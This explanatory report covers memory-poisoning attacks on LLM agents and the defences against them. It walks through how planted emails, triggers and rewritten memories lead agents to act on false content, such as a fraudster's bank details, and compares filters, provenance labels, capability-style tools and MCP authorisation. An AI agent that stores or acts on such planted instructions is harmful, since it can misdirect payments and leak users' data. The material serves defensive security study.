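The false bank details belong in the fourth row. By these figures, such a message would work about once in 200 attempts on OpenClaw and more than once in four on HERMES, although both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES saves more freely and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also loads its saved memory into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a tool to do so.

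These habits help an agent with long tasks, so its developers have a reason to want them. The exact numbers are less certain than the difference between the two agents. Dash and colleagues used one model. For email, Slack and web pages, they put the planted text directly in the context, marked as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it.

### Getting past memory that filters and rewrites

Rewriting before storage defeated AgentPoison most of the time, so Wang and colleagues designed an attack, also called MemPoison, to survive rewriting. It joins the trigger phrase and the malicious content in one sentence whose parts depend on each other, so that the software is less likely to separate them. The trigger resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because models tend to copy names exactly when they paraphrase. Wang and colleagues also adjusted the trigger so that requests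 containing it retrieve the false entry and other requests don't.

The attack was tested on personal, medical and financial agents, each with 2,000 harmless memory entries and a single poisoned one. Across three memory systems that filter and rewrite entries, it succeeded between 77% and 95% of the time. MINJA succeeded only 1% to 26% of the time on the same systems, partly because they broke up its chains of reasoning or discarded parts of them.

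They then attacked Hermes Agent, the system that Dash and colleagues call HERMES, through its normal chat window. They presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference, then opened a new session and asked a medical question containing the trigger. The attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models they tried, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6.

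When a separate memory system did the saving and Claude only answered from what it retrieved, the result was very different, and the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training helps more when the model decides what to save than when it uses an entry already in memory. The two tests also differed in other ways, so they don't prove this, but the explanation is plausible because a suspicious claim is easier to recognise when it comes from a stranger than when it appears among the agent's own notes.

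MemPoison requires more of the attacker than GhostWriter does. The attacker has to get the trigger phrase into a later request, perhaps by hiding it in a document that the user asks the agent to summarise. In the Hermes test, the attacker also typed into the victim's chat, which a fraudster writing from outside cannot do.

### Why the rates are not comparable

| Test | Attacker's access | What counts as success | Result |
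|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | Asks questions of a shared agent | A victim's query gets the planted reasoning | 76.8% |
| MINJA, re-examined | The same | The agent uses the wrong patient's data | 0% to 62% |
| MPBench | Controls some material the agent reads | The planted instruction is in memory | 50.46% |
| GhostWriter | Sends an email or calendar invitation | The agent later acts on the false content | About 60% |
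| MemPoison, three memory systems | Talks to the agent and gets a trigger into a later request | The answer follows the planted content | 77% to 95% |

MPBench's figure counts writes to memory, so the closest comparison is GhostWriter's 98%, not its 60%. Even those two figures are not fully comparable, because GhostWriter's agents processed every message into memory, while OpenClaw's model chose what to save. The table therefore doesn't show that MPBench's attacks are weaker than GhostWriter's.

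The tests also used different models and different numbers of memory entries, from none to thousands. None of them included Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. A rate can depend heavily on the design of the memory, as MINJA's did when it fell from 76.8% to 26% or less on systems that rewrite their entries.

In most of the tests, saving a false entry was easier than getting the agent to act on it. *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project by Arora, Menon and Wang, tested an attacker that learned by trial and error. The attacker became good at getting entries saved and retrieved, but still had difficulty taking complete control of the agent's behaviour. A high injection rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the likely damage.

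### Delayed effects

Even when a false entry works, the harm may come long after it is written. Researchers at the University of Calgary studied this delay in 2,614 simulated attacks, each lasting several steps. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, one of the researchers describes four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The team tracked each agent's behavior over time as well as whether the attack eventually succeeded.

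Some attacks looked like normal behaviour for most of an interaction. Slow drift and backdoor triggers in particular could pass evaluations that examined one step at a time, and their effects appeared only in later interactions. The article doesn't name the models or give success rates. But it suggests that a company that tests its assistant only on the day a suspicious email arrives could wrongly conclude that the email did nothing.

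### Cases in real products

Dash and colleagues list three "real-world incidents" in commercial systems. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the first in February 2025, in *Hacking Gemini's memory with prompt injection and delayed tool invocation*. His attack on Google's assistant delayed the tool call that changes the memory, and according to Schneider this bypassed the assistant's runtime safeguards.

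The second concerns Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described it in October 2025 in *When AI remembers too much*. According to AlgeriaTech's account of the work, a compromised web page planted instructions in an agent's long-term memory. The instructions survived the end of the session, entered the agent's prompts in later conversations and made the agent leak the conversation history without the user's knowledge. Unit 42 built this as a proof of concept, so it is not strictly an incident.

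Microsoft's security researchers published the third, *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, in February 2026. They reported a rise in "AI recommendation poisoning", which means planting entries that bias what an assistant later recommends. It is the only one of the three that points to people using the technique for gain.

Attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly, according to a head of threat intelligence cited in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026). They may have little need to, because a criminal who can trick an agent into acting at once doesn't have to plant a false memory and wait for the agent to use it. Torres and colleagues cite one such case from June 2026, in which hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's support chatbot into giving them access.

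Some attacks may also go unrecognised. A company that discovers a misdirected payment would have to trace it to a note its assistant saved weeks earlier, and then trace the note to an email. Dash and colleagues found that current systems have no robust way of recording where a memory entry came from.

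## Memory designs that limit a false entry

A developer can limit a false entry before the agent saves it, while it is stored, when a later session retrieves it, or when the agent is about to act on it. The false bank details are hard to catch at each of these points because the email contains a plausible fact and no command for a filter to find.

| Design | Where it acts | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
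|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persistence by default | Before writing | Effects on later sessions | A payment in the same session | The agent forgets useful things too |
| Separate stores per user and task | In the store | Spread to other users and jobs | Harm within the store that the email reached | Agents cannot share what they learn |
| Read-only policy and instruction files | In the store | Changes to the agent's rules and routines | False facts | A person has to make each update |
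| Checks before writing | Before writing | Commands, and claims that conflict with known facts | Plausible new facts | Extra model calls, and some true notes refused |
| Provenance labels | From writing to the tool call | Sensitive actions based on an outsider's claim | Entries with a wrong or missing label | Genuine changes need confirmation |
| Screening at retrieval | At retrieval | Suspicious entries that passed earlier checks | Plausible entries that nothing contradicts | Some useful entries withheld |
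| Expiry | In the store | Effects after the expiry date | Effects before it | True entries lapse too |
| Deletion with everything derived | After discovery | Further use of the entry and its copies | Actions already taken | Some true entries go as well |

### Saving less and sharing less

An agent that saves nothing by default cannot carry a false entry into a later session. Ouyang and Hou (2026) simulated an agent that receives no stored memories in *Memlineage*. Withholding memory blocked all three of their scripted attacks, but the agent also failed all four legitimate tasks, because each depended on memory. They cite an evaluation by Leong (2026) in which filters largely failed against delayed attacks, while removing recall protected most of the models tested.

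A company can keep much of the benefit of memory by switching it off only for facts that another system already stores. The supplier register contains every supplier's bank details, so the office assistant doesn't need its own copy. It can remember that a supplier invoices on the fifth of the month and look up the account number each time.

Giving each user a separate memory store prevents an attack like MINJA, which relies on a memory shared by many users, from reaching anyone else. But it doesn't make the store that receives the false entry any safer. The attackers in the MPBench benchmark by Dash and colleagues never shared a store with their victims, and many of their attacks still worked. Separating stores by task could prevent the payment task from using a note saved while the assistant was sorting the inbox. In the running example, though, the assistant reads the email while looking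 for invoices to pay, so the note would go into the payment store anyway.

Read-only files can protect procedural memory, which holds the agent's standing instructions, policies and saved routines. The harness blocks the agent from changing these files, and a person makes the updates. The agent loses some of its ability to improve with practice, although it could still propose a change for someone to approve. This design would not keep out the false account number, which would go into the agent's ordinary notes.

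### Checking the text before saving it

Developers already have filters for prompt injection, so the easiest way to check memory would be to reuse them. Dash and colleagues tested four of these filters on MPBench as published, then retested three after retraining or adapting them to memory poisoning. They counted attacks with a recognisable pattern, such as a command or a repeated claim, separately from attacks that look like ordinary content, such as a false fact.

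| Filter | All attacks caught | Harmless text flagged | Attacks with a pattern caught | Ordinary-looking attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| PIGuard, adapted | 47.7% | 5.3% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| CommandSans, adapted | 61.0% | 8.7% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
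| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 2.7% | 74.5% | 42.3% |

Of the filters as published, PromptArmor, which has a large language model inspect the text, did best. But every version of every filter missed more than half of the ordinary-looking attacks, and Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural. PIGuard's improvement from 18.3% to 46.7% suggests that training can help somewhat, though it also raises more false alarms.

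Torres and colleagues ran a test closer to the supplier's email. They wrote each malicious message in two versions, one that gave orders and one that stated false facts or made polite requests. PromptArmor's method, running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of the versions that gave orders and 6% of the others. DataFilter caught none of either kind.

The attack in Karunanidhi (2026), *Utility Under Attack*, contains no instructions. Karunanidhi used LongMemEval, a benchmark that asks questions about long chat histories, and had a model write three short false exchanges for each of 120 questions. In one case, the user has 20 Spotify playlists and the false memory gives the number as 15. The 360 false entries made up about 1.2% of the stored memories. With them in place, the share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%.

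The memory system was Aegis, an open-source product from Karunanidhi's own company. It puts each new entry through up to four stages of checks, ending with a language model. These checks blocked none of the 360 false entries, although in a separate test they caught 83% of indirect prompt injections and flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words.

Karunanidhi argues that a better text filter would not solve this, because a false statement can look exactly like a true one. The filter could reject the false statement only if it already had the right answer. A useful check on the supplier's new account therefore has to use a source outside the email, such as the register or a phone call to a number the company already has.

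### AM-Sentry: judging the source as well as the text

Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry that also takes into account where a message came from. It has three policies for deciding what to save, labelled S1 to S3 from loosest to strictest. Each policy can run with or without a screen that inspects memories again at retrieval, which makes six configurations.

Under S1, a language model gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the information might be useful later. Under S2, the model scores four properties between 0 and 1: usefulness *u*, reliability *r*, type *t* and origin *o*. Ordinary code then calculates

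*U* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

*V* = *t* × (1 − *o*)

and saves the entry only if *U*, its overall usefulness, is above 0.4 and *V*, its vulnerability, is below 0.6. An instruction has type 1.0, contact information 0.1 and a plain fact 0. An untrusted email has origin 0.2.

This formula has a serious gap when applied to the bank details. If the model classes the account number as a fact, *V* = 0 × 0.8 = 0, so the number passes the vulnerability test no matter who sent it. If the model also rates the number as essential for future payments, *U* is at least 0.6 even when reliability is zero, and S2 would save the number.

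S3 suits this case better. The model fills in a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the entry could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone can verify it. The code rejects an entry if it looks too likely to cause harm. Otherwise it weighs the remaining points, counting the source and sensitive data more heavily. A second model then looks for signs that the message manipulated the first. New bank details from outside the company should score badly on several of these points even when the change is genuine, so a person would have to enter genuine changes.

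When the agent retrieves memories, the screen drops any that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, contain instructions, or contain unverifiable claims from an untrusted source.

The table covers the polite and factual messages, which were the hardest to detect. The figures without the screen measure how often the agent saved the false content, while those with the screen measure how often the content went on to change the agent's behaviour.

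| Configuration | Attack success | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Saved about 80% of the time with DeepSeek, 97% with GPT-5.4-mini and nearly always with Gemini | GPT-5.4-mini chose the right tool less often |
| S2 | Saved 70–84% of the time with Gemini and at best 71% with GPT-5.4-mini, with little change for DeepSeek | Answers sometimes rated better than with no defence |
| S3 | Saved 15% of the time on average, but 77% with Llama | Small loss |
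| S1 with screen | Much lower than S1 alone | Small loss |
| S2 with screen | Similar to S1 with screen | Small loss |
| S3 with screen | Behaviour changed less than 12% of the time on average, but 20% with Llama | Small loss |

The usefulness results come from A-Mem, one of the five memory systems tested. Its score for how closely answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly fell by between 0.01 and 0.04. The losses were larger with Llama 3.1 8B, which also refused many legitimate memories. ExpeL tended to do worse as the policy became stricter.

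S3 with the screen is a large improvement on the roughly 60% without any defence. But the attackers did not know about the defence or adapt to it, and adaptive attackers have broken many defences that looked this good. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights in the formulas by intuition.

### Claims spread over several entries

A fraudster could split the false claim across messages, so that each saved note looks harmless and only the combination misleads. *MemPoison: Uncovering Persistent Memory Threats* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests defences against this. Its benchmark, which is separate from the attack of the same name by Wang and colleagues, has 1,227 cases at three levels: a single harmful entry, several entries that do harm only together, and an entry that stays dormant until a particular situation arises, such as a monthly report.

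The study compared 12 defences across ten models. The table shows a selection, with the share of cases in which the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted. The last column gives accuracy on tasks without an attack.

| Defence | Single entry | Several entries | Dormant entry | All attacks | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% | 94.4% |
| Favour reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% | 94.0% |
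| PromptGuard, an injection classifier | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 27.7% | 93.3% |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 93.7% |
| Language model judges each write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% | 93.8% |
| Combined defence | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% | 93.8% |

The consistency check nearly eliminated single-entry attacks but was much weaker against the other two kinds, because it checked each entry on its own. Favouring reliable sources helped little except against attacks spread over several entries. Those attacks work only if the agent retrieves all the pieces together, so demoting one piece can stop them. The combined defence, which used source weighting, checks before writing and a filter for unusual entries, did best at every level.

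The 4.8% seems to conflict with Karunanidhi's finding that checks blocked none of the 360 false entries. The results differ partly because Gao and colleagues defined their single-entry attacks as ones that are visibly malicious when the agent saves them. A consistency check may also be able to compare a new entry with what is already in memory. If memory holds the supplier's real account number, for example, a false one contradicts it. The same check would also flag a genuine change of bank, and accuracy on tasks without an attack is weak evidence of how often that would happen.

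Agents that stored incoming text intact were the easiest to corrupt, while those that broke it into separate facts were harder to corrupt.

### Ranking memories by source

When checks before writing fail, a memory system can still favour trusted sources at retrieval. Aegis gives each memory a score and returns the highest. The score is a sum of several terms, of which two matter here:

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust

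Similarity measures how closely the memory matches the query. Trust depends only on the channel the memory came through, and is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted material such as web pages. The weights *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ set how much each counts.

Suppose a true entry from a trusted channel competes with a false one from an untrusted channel, and the other terms are equal. The true entry ranks higher if

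*w*ₛ × *s*(true) + 0.7*w*ₜ > *w*ₛ × *s*(false)

where *s* is similarity. Rearranged, this becomes

*s*(false) − *s*(true) < 0.7*w*ₜ / *w*ₛ.

The right-hand side is the largest similarity gap that trust can outweigh. Aegis shipped with *w*ₛ = 0.60 and *w*ₜ = 0.15, so that gap was 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175.

Karunanidhi's false entries reused the wording of the questions, which raised their similarity 0.32 above that of the genuine evidence, nearly twice the margin. The defence therefore had almost no effect, with 31.7% of questions answered correctly compared with 30.0% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. A fraudster could gain a similar advantage by writing an email that closely resembles a request to pay the supplier.

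Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 widens the margin, the extra similarity an untrusted memory needs to outrank a trusted one, to 0.245 / 0.45 = 0.544. Accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%, and a false entry came first for 2% of questions, down from 100% without the defence. But the new weights also shut out honest material from untrusted channels. If a trusted memory has a similarity of 0.5, an untrusted one needs a similarity above 1.04 to outrank it, and similarity cannot exceed 1.

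Karunanidhi tested how source ranking affects genuine evidence by labelling that evidence as untrusted and leaving out the attack. With source ranking off, the agent answered 85.8% of questions correctly. With the higher trust weight, it retrieved none of the evidence, answered 4.2% correctly and declined to answer most of the rest. The office assistant gets most of its useful information from suppliers' emails, so this would leave it with almost no usable memory.

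In another test, where untrusted channels carried mostly harmless but irrelevant material, the same weights raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%. Part of that gain came from removing irrelevant material rather than false entries.

Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of the trust weight works. The experiments tested only two settings, so the claim about those in between is based on arithmetic. Stopping this attack requires a margin above 0.32, so an honest untrusted entry would have to beat most of its trusted competitors by more than that to be among the 15 memories the agent retrieves. That will often be impossible when the memories cover similar topics, but it depends on how the similarity scores are distributed, and Karunanidhi used only one embedding model.

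The proposed alternative is to limit how many retrieved memories may come from untrusted channels and reserve the remaining places for trusted ones. For example, a system that retrieves 15 memories might allow at most three untrusted entries. False entries could then take no more than those three places, however closely they matched the query, and honest material from untrusted channels could still compete for the same places. Karunanidhi had not built or tested this design.

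Reserved places would keep the real account number from being crowded out, but the false number could still appear beside it, and the model would have to choose between them. If the memory held no trusted entry about that supplier, the reserved places would go to less relevant notes and the false number would be the only candidate.

### MemLineage: labels that follow an entry

Ranking controls what the model sees. Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, lets the model see a doubtful entry but stops it from using that entry to justify a sensitive action. It relies on provenance, a record of where each entry came from and what it was derived from.

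When the agent saves an entry, MemLineage stores these details with the text:

- who wrote it, such as the user, the agent, a tool or an outside source
- cryptographic fingerprints of the original data and of the context at the time
- a trust level, from 0 for trusted to 3 for external
- its parents, meaning the earlier entries or outside material that may have influenced it, each with a weight between 0 and 1
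- the time and a digital signature, which reveals any later change to the entry or its label.

MemLineage also adds a fingerprint of each entry to a log that allows additions but no silent removals.

A signature alone would not stop the supplier fraud. The assistant itself writes the note about the new account, so the signature is genuine. The label has to come from the note's parents, by this rule:

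trust level of new entry = highest trust level among parents with weight above *τ*

Higher numbers mean less trust, so one external parent is enough to make the new entry external. The threshold *τ* excludes parents that had little influence. The simplest version counts every item that was in the context when the agent wrote the entry as a parent with weight 1. Another version uses a second language model to estimate each parent's influence.

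In the running example, the email has level 3, and the assistant's note also gets level 3 because the email is its parent. If the assistant later combines that note with trusted entries in a summary of supplier accounts, the summary gets level 3 too. Systems that track data only within one task lose these labels when the task ends, but MemLineage stores them with the entry.

In a later session, MemLineage checks the signature of each retrieved entry and adds the entry's label to the context. When the model proposes a sensitive tool call, an enforcement point checks the source of each important value. A policy for payments might accept an account number from a trusted bill or from the user's current request, but not from an external email. If the policy doesn't allow the number's source, the enforcement point can refuse the call, ask the user, remove the untrusted entry and let the model try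 again, or replace the number with one from a trusted source.

This design blocks the false bank details without having to detect that they are false. The account number came from an outside email, so the agent cannot use it to decide where the money goes. The design would also block a genuine new number until someone confirmed it.

### How well MemLineage worked

Ouyang and Hou's main results come from scripted tests of three attacks, with no live model. In the first attack, an unregistered writer plants an entry. In the second, false content arrives through a route that the agent accepts. In the third, the attacker plants only raw material, and the agent's own summary turns it into a harmful entry. Signatures alone stopped only the first attack, while MemLineage stopped all three and allowed all four legitimate tasks. These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they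 are not attack success rates, because each script has only one possible outcome.

In small tests with live models, an agent summarised an outside document into memory and used the summary in a second session. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the harmful tool call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model made the call, but with so few trials the true rates could be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.2 never made the call, even without a defence.

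Ouyang and Hou also tried the enforcement point on six banking cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. An agent set up to trust tool results carried out the attack in all six cases without a defence and in none with MemLineage. Refusing bad calls let the agent finish the user's task in two cases, and replacing the attacker's values with trusted ones raised that to four. But the benchmark supplied the correct bill details, whereas a company would need a reliable source for them, such as the supplier register. The cases each run within a single session, so they test the enforcement point but not how labels are inherited through memory.

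Checking each value separately allows more useful work than refusing every sensitive action whenever the context contains something untrusted. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, the blanket refusal allowed none of the intended actions, while the separate checks allowed nine and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. The checks added only about 0.2 milliseconds to save an entry and 0.7 milliseconds to check eight retrieved entries.

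MemLineage's main weakness is that it trusts an entry when it finds no influential parent. This can happen if the agent fails to record a parent or if the second model underestimates a parent's influence. The label can also be lost over a series of summaries. Suppose the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each step. At the fifth step it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary loses the label and counts as trusted.

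Counting everything in the context as a parent avoids the fading but marks many harmless entries as untrusted. MemLineage can also block sensitive actions that are based on an entry with no recorded parent. In the scripted tests, this rule blocked one of the four legitimate tasks, in which the user had directly saved a reminder to send an email.

Louck (2026), as summarised by Karunanidhi, raises a more general objection. An attacker may be able to make a claim look trustworthy by having a trusted tool repeat it or by creating several sources that seem to confirm it. Louck argues that no defence based only on content or derivation can withstand this, and that a system has to permanently record an entry's origin when it is written and require independent corroboration before trusting it more. For the office assistant, a second email confirming the new account should not increase trust in it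 if the same fraudster could have sent both emails.

### Expiry and deletion

Expiry limits how long a false entry can do harm. If notes about payment details expire after 30 days, a false account number can redirect payments only during that time. Expiry does not protect a payment due this week, and it also removes correct details after 30 days.

Derived entries also have to inherit an expiry date. If the assistant's record of a successful payment to the fraudster gets a new 30-day expiry period, regular payments could keep the false number in memory indefinitely. Giving each new entry the earliest expiry date among the entries it was derived from would prevent this.

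Deleting the original note leaves behind every summary and payment record based on it. With parent links like those in MemLineage, a company can find and remove every entry derived directly or indirectly from the supplier's email. MemLineage's log would keep evidence that each deleted entry had existed and record why it was removed.

Experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that removing false entries works if the company finds the right ones. The researchers reran cases in which a planted entry had corrupted the agent's answer, this time without the entry. The answer returned to normal in 95.7% of single-entry cases and 92.2% of dormant ones. For attacks spread over several entries, the figure was 88.9%, which required removing all the pieces together.

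How much to delete depends on how the system records parents. If it counts everything in the context as a parent, one false note that the assistant retrieved during many tasks becomes a parent of many true entries, and deleting them all could destroy months of useful memory. If it records only influential parents, some copies of the false number may remain. A company could instead quarantine the derived entries and restore those that match its own records. Neither deletion nor quarantine recovers money already sent, so the company also has to search its payment records for transfers to the false account.

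## Whose authority a tool call carries

Suppose the false account number gets past every memory control and the assistant tries to send money to it. The payment system usually checks three things before it acts. It checks identity, or who is calling, which here is the office assistant working for an employee in accounts. It checks authentication, the proof of that identity, which is typically a token (a string of characters sent with each request). It also checks authorisation, or what the caller may do, such as pay invoices up to a limit.

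The fraudster's payment passes all three checks because the caller is the assistant, its token is genuine, and it has permission to pay invoices. None of the checks covers who wanted the money sent to that account.

### The confused deputy

An assistant that makes this payment is a confused deputy. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the "nearly true story" behind the name. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, let customers run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there.

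The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer specified the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources, the company and the customer, with no way to state which one it was using when it opened a file. Checking file names would not have fixed this, because a check for the billing file would miss other sensitive files and a ban on the whole directory would block some legitimate requests. Tymshare then let programs choose explicitly between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two, and some permissions had nothing to do with files.

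The office assistant is in much the same position. The company authorizes it to make payments, and the employee asks it to pay this week's invoices. The fraudster supplies only an account number, just as Tymshare's customer supplied only a file name, and the assistant uses the company's authority to pay that account.

The assistant is harder to fix than the compiler. The compiler followed fixed code, so a programmer could at least tell which file names came from the customer. A language model can't reliably identify who wrote the account number, so if the harness relied on the model to identify who authorized a payment, a persuasive email could cause it to give the wrong answer.

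### Four ways to grant permission

The harm from this confusion depends on the permission the assistant holds when it reads the email. The table shows the running example under four common kinds of grant. A service account is a login that belongs to software instead of a person.

| Grant | What the assistant can use | What the false email can reach | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's full token | Everything the employee can use | Payments to any account, the whole mailbox, and the supplier register if the employee can edit it | Far more access than the task needs |
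| A shared service account | Everything that any employee's assistant needs | The same, plus other employees' mail and files | Logs may not show whose request led to a payment |
| A token limited to certain operations | Reading invoices and making payments | Payments to any account, but no changes to the register | Someone has to choose the operations in advance |
| A short-lived grant for one task | Paying listed invoices to registered accounts until this evening | No payment to the new account | Each task needs a new grant |

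The US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), gives a real example of an overly broad grant. MCP is an open standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. Users gave the MCP software for GitHub, a code-hosting site, blanket access to act for them in both public and private projects. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private content and publish it without the users' knowledge.

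A shared account also makes ordinary mistakes more serious. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests guardrails for agents that use tools, counted agents' policy-breaking calls by type. Authorisation failures were the most common, at 572 calls, of which 268 acted on something the customer did not own. If the agent's account can open every customer's records, its permissions do not stop such a call.

Limiting a token to certain operations protects the register but not the payment, because "make payments" covers payments to anyone. A short token lifetime doesn't help much, since the assistant reads the email during the task, while the grant is still valid. The protection in the last row comes from fixing the invoices and the payees. The list has to come from the accounting system, because one the assistant compiles from the mailbox may include the fraudster's number.

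### Ambient authority and capabilities

The broad grants in the table create ambient authority, which is permission that any code in the agent can use simply because it runs there. If the harness stores a payment token in its settings and attaches it to every payment call, a call prompted by the fraudster's email carries the same token as one prompted by the employee.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. Under his design, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging output. The compiler would never look up a file by name, so a customer could not direct it to the billing file just by knowing that file's name.

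UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* show how to limit a compiler's file access on an ordinary operating system. A small launcher program opens the debugging file using its own limited permissions and passes the opened file to the compiler. The compiler can't reach a file that nobody has passed to it, even by guessing.

For the office assistant, a conventional payment tool takes an account number and an amount, and the model fills in both. A capability-style tool instead takes a reference to one approved invoice, for which the accounting system has already fixed the payee and the amount. The model can choose which invoice to pay, but the tool has no field for the fraudster's account number. The reference could also stop working after one use, which would prevent a double payment.

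Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capabilities are fundamentally different. Their result supports Hardy's view that better lists of who may open which file would not have solved Tymshare's problem.

Hardy also reported that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than equivalent systems built on access lists, though his company developed a capability system and so had a stake in the comparison. He warned that adding capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. This warning is relevant to agents because most companies will connect them to older mail, file and payment systems.

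An agent can still use its capabilities badly. An assistant with references to a dozen approved invoices could pay one that the employee meant to dispute. Capabilities also work less well for open-ended requests, because nobody can give the agent a reference to something it hasn't found yet.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach their tools through MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of its software kits at more than 400 million a month. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of the agent's software that connects to it. The current Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, released on 28 July, bases authorisation on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets people give one program access to another service without sharing their password. It works as follows:

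1. The client asks an authorisation server for a token and names the MCP server that it wants to use.
2. The authorisation server asks the user to log in and agree, if necessary, and issues a token for that MCP server.
3. The client sends the token with its requests.
4. The MCP server checks that the token was issued for its own use.

The naming in step 1 and the check in step 4 tie a token to one destination, but only if the authorisation server supports this. The Model Context Protocol specification has required both steps since June 2025. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, writes that developers still widely omit them.

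The specification also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards a client's token to another service. If the assistant's token for the supplier-files server also worked at the payment service, anyone who broke into the files server could forward the token and make payments as the assistant, and the payment service would record the wrong caller. Even an uncompromised files server could become a confused deputy if a request caused it to forward the token. A server that needs another service should obtain a separate token for it. The same danger arises when agents pass tokens to one another.

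The July version of the Model Context Protocol tightened the rules for the credentials that identify a client to an authorisation server. According to the protocol's list of changes, clients must store these credentials under the name of the authorisation server that issued them, must not use them with another, and must register again if the authorisation server changes. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that a client has to keep track of which credentials belong where because a deployment may involve several systems and organisations.

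Authorisation remains optional in MCP. The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), also advised against using the authorisation procedure for servers that communicate with the client through a local channel on the same machine. These servers take their credentials from the environment they run in, which is a form of ambient authority.

A company that follows every MCP authorisation rule could still pay the fraudster, because the assistant would have a valid token, issued for the right server, with permission to make payments. Those rules control which client may use which server, so the company needs further rules to control where the money goes.

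### What MCP leaves to implementers

The NSA published its guidance in May 2026, so it covers the version of MCP before July's. The agency concludes that MCP's security depends more on careful implementation than on guarantees in the protocol.

MCP doesn't define how to link a session to an identity, so each developer decides whether and how to do it. Many leave out authentication. Those who include it often don't separate roles, for example between users who may read a record and users who may change or delete it. If a company wants its assistant to read the supplier register but never edit it, someone has to build that restriction.

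Implementers also decide how long tokens last. The NSA found that the core MCP specification didn't require tokens to expire and didn't specify how to renew or revoke them. MCP itself also doesn't ensure that a repeated request takes effect only once, so developers have to make sure that a payment call sent twice, by accident or by an attacker, doesn't pay the supplier twice.

A user's approval of a server can go out of date because the server's tools may later change, often without a new request for consent. In one demonstration, researchers built a malicious server that showed a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it with a malicious one after the server's second use. The new description manipulated the client into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted server.

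Developers also largely decide what to log, and some record little or nothing. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. After a fraud, such a log could show which employee's request led to the payment and what account number the assistant sent. The NSA also recommends running each tool with the least access it needs and checking the parameters of every call.

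### Progent's rules on tools and arguments

A token that permits payments usually can't restrict which account they go to. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls this with rules on a call's arguments, the values the model fills in. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments. A rule for the office assistant might allow a payment only if the account is in the supplier register and the amount is below $5,000.

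Ordinary code checks every proposed call against the rules. It applies the rules that forbid calls first, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches neither. By default, the model receives an error message when a call is blocked and can continue with the rest of the task.

Nobody can write rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes the first set from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside material. The agent may need more permissions later. For example, if a user asks it to do the tasks listed in an email, it learns which tools it needs only after opening the email. The language model can then propose new rules, but an attacker may have influenced what the model read.

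Progent therefore compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P*′ using a solver, a program that can prove or disprove logical statements. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that *P* allows. If

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this "monotonic confinement", because the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

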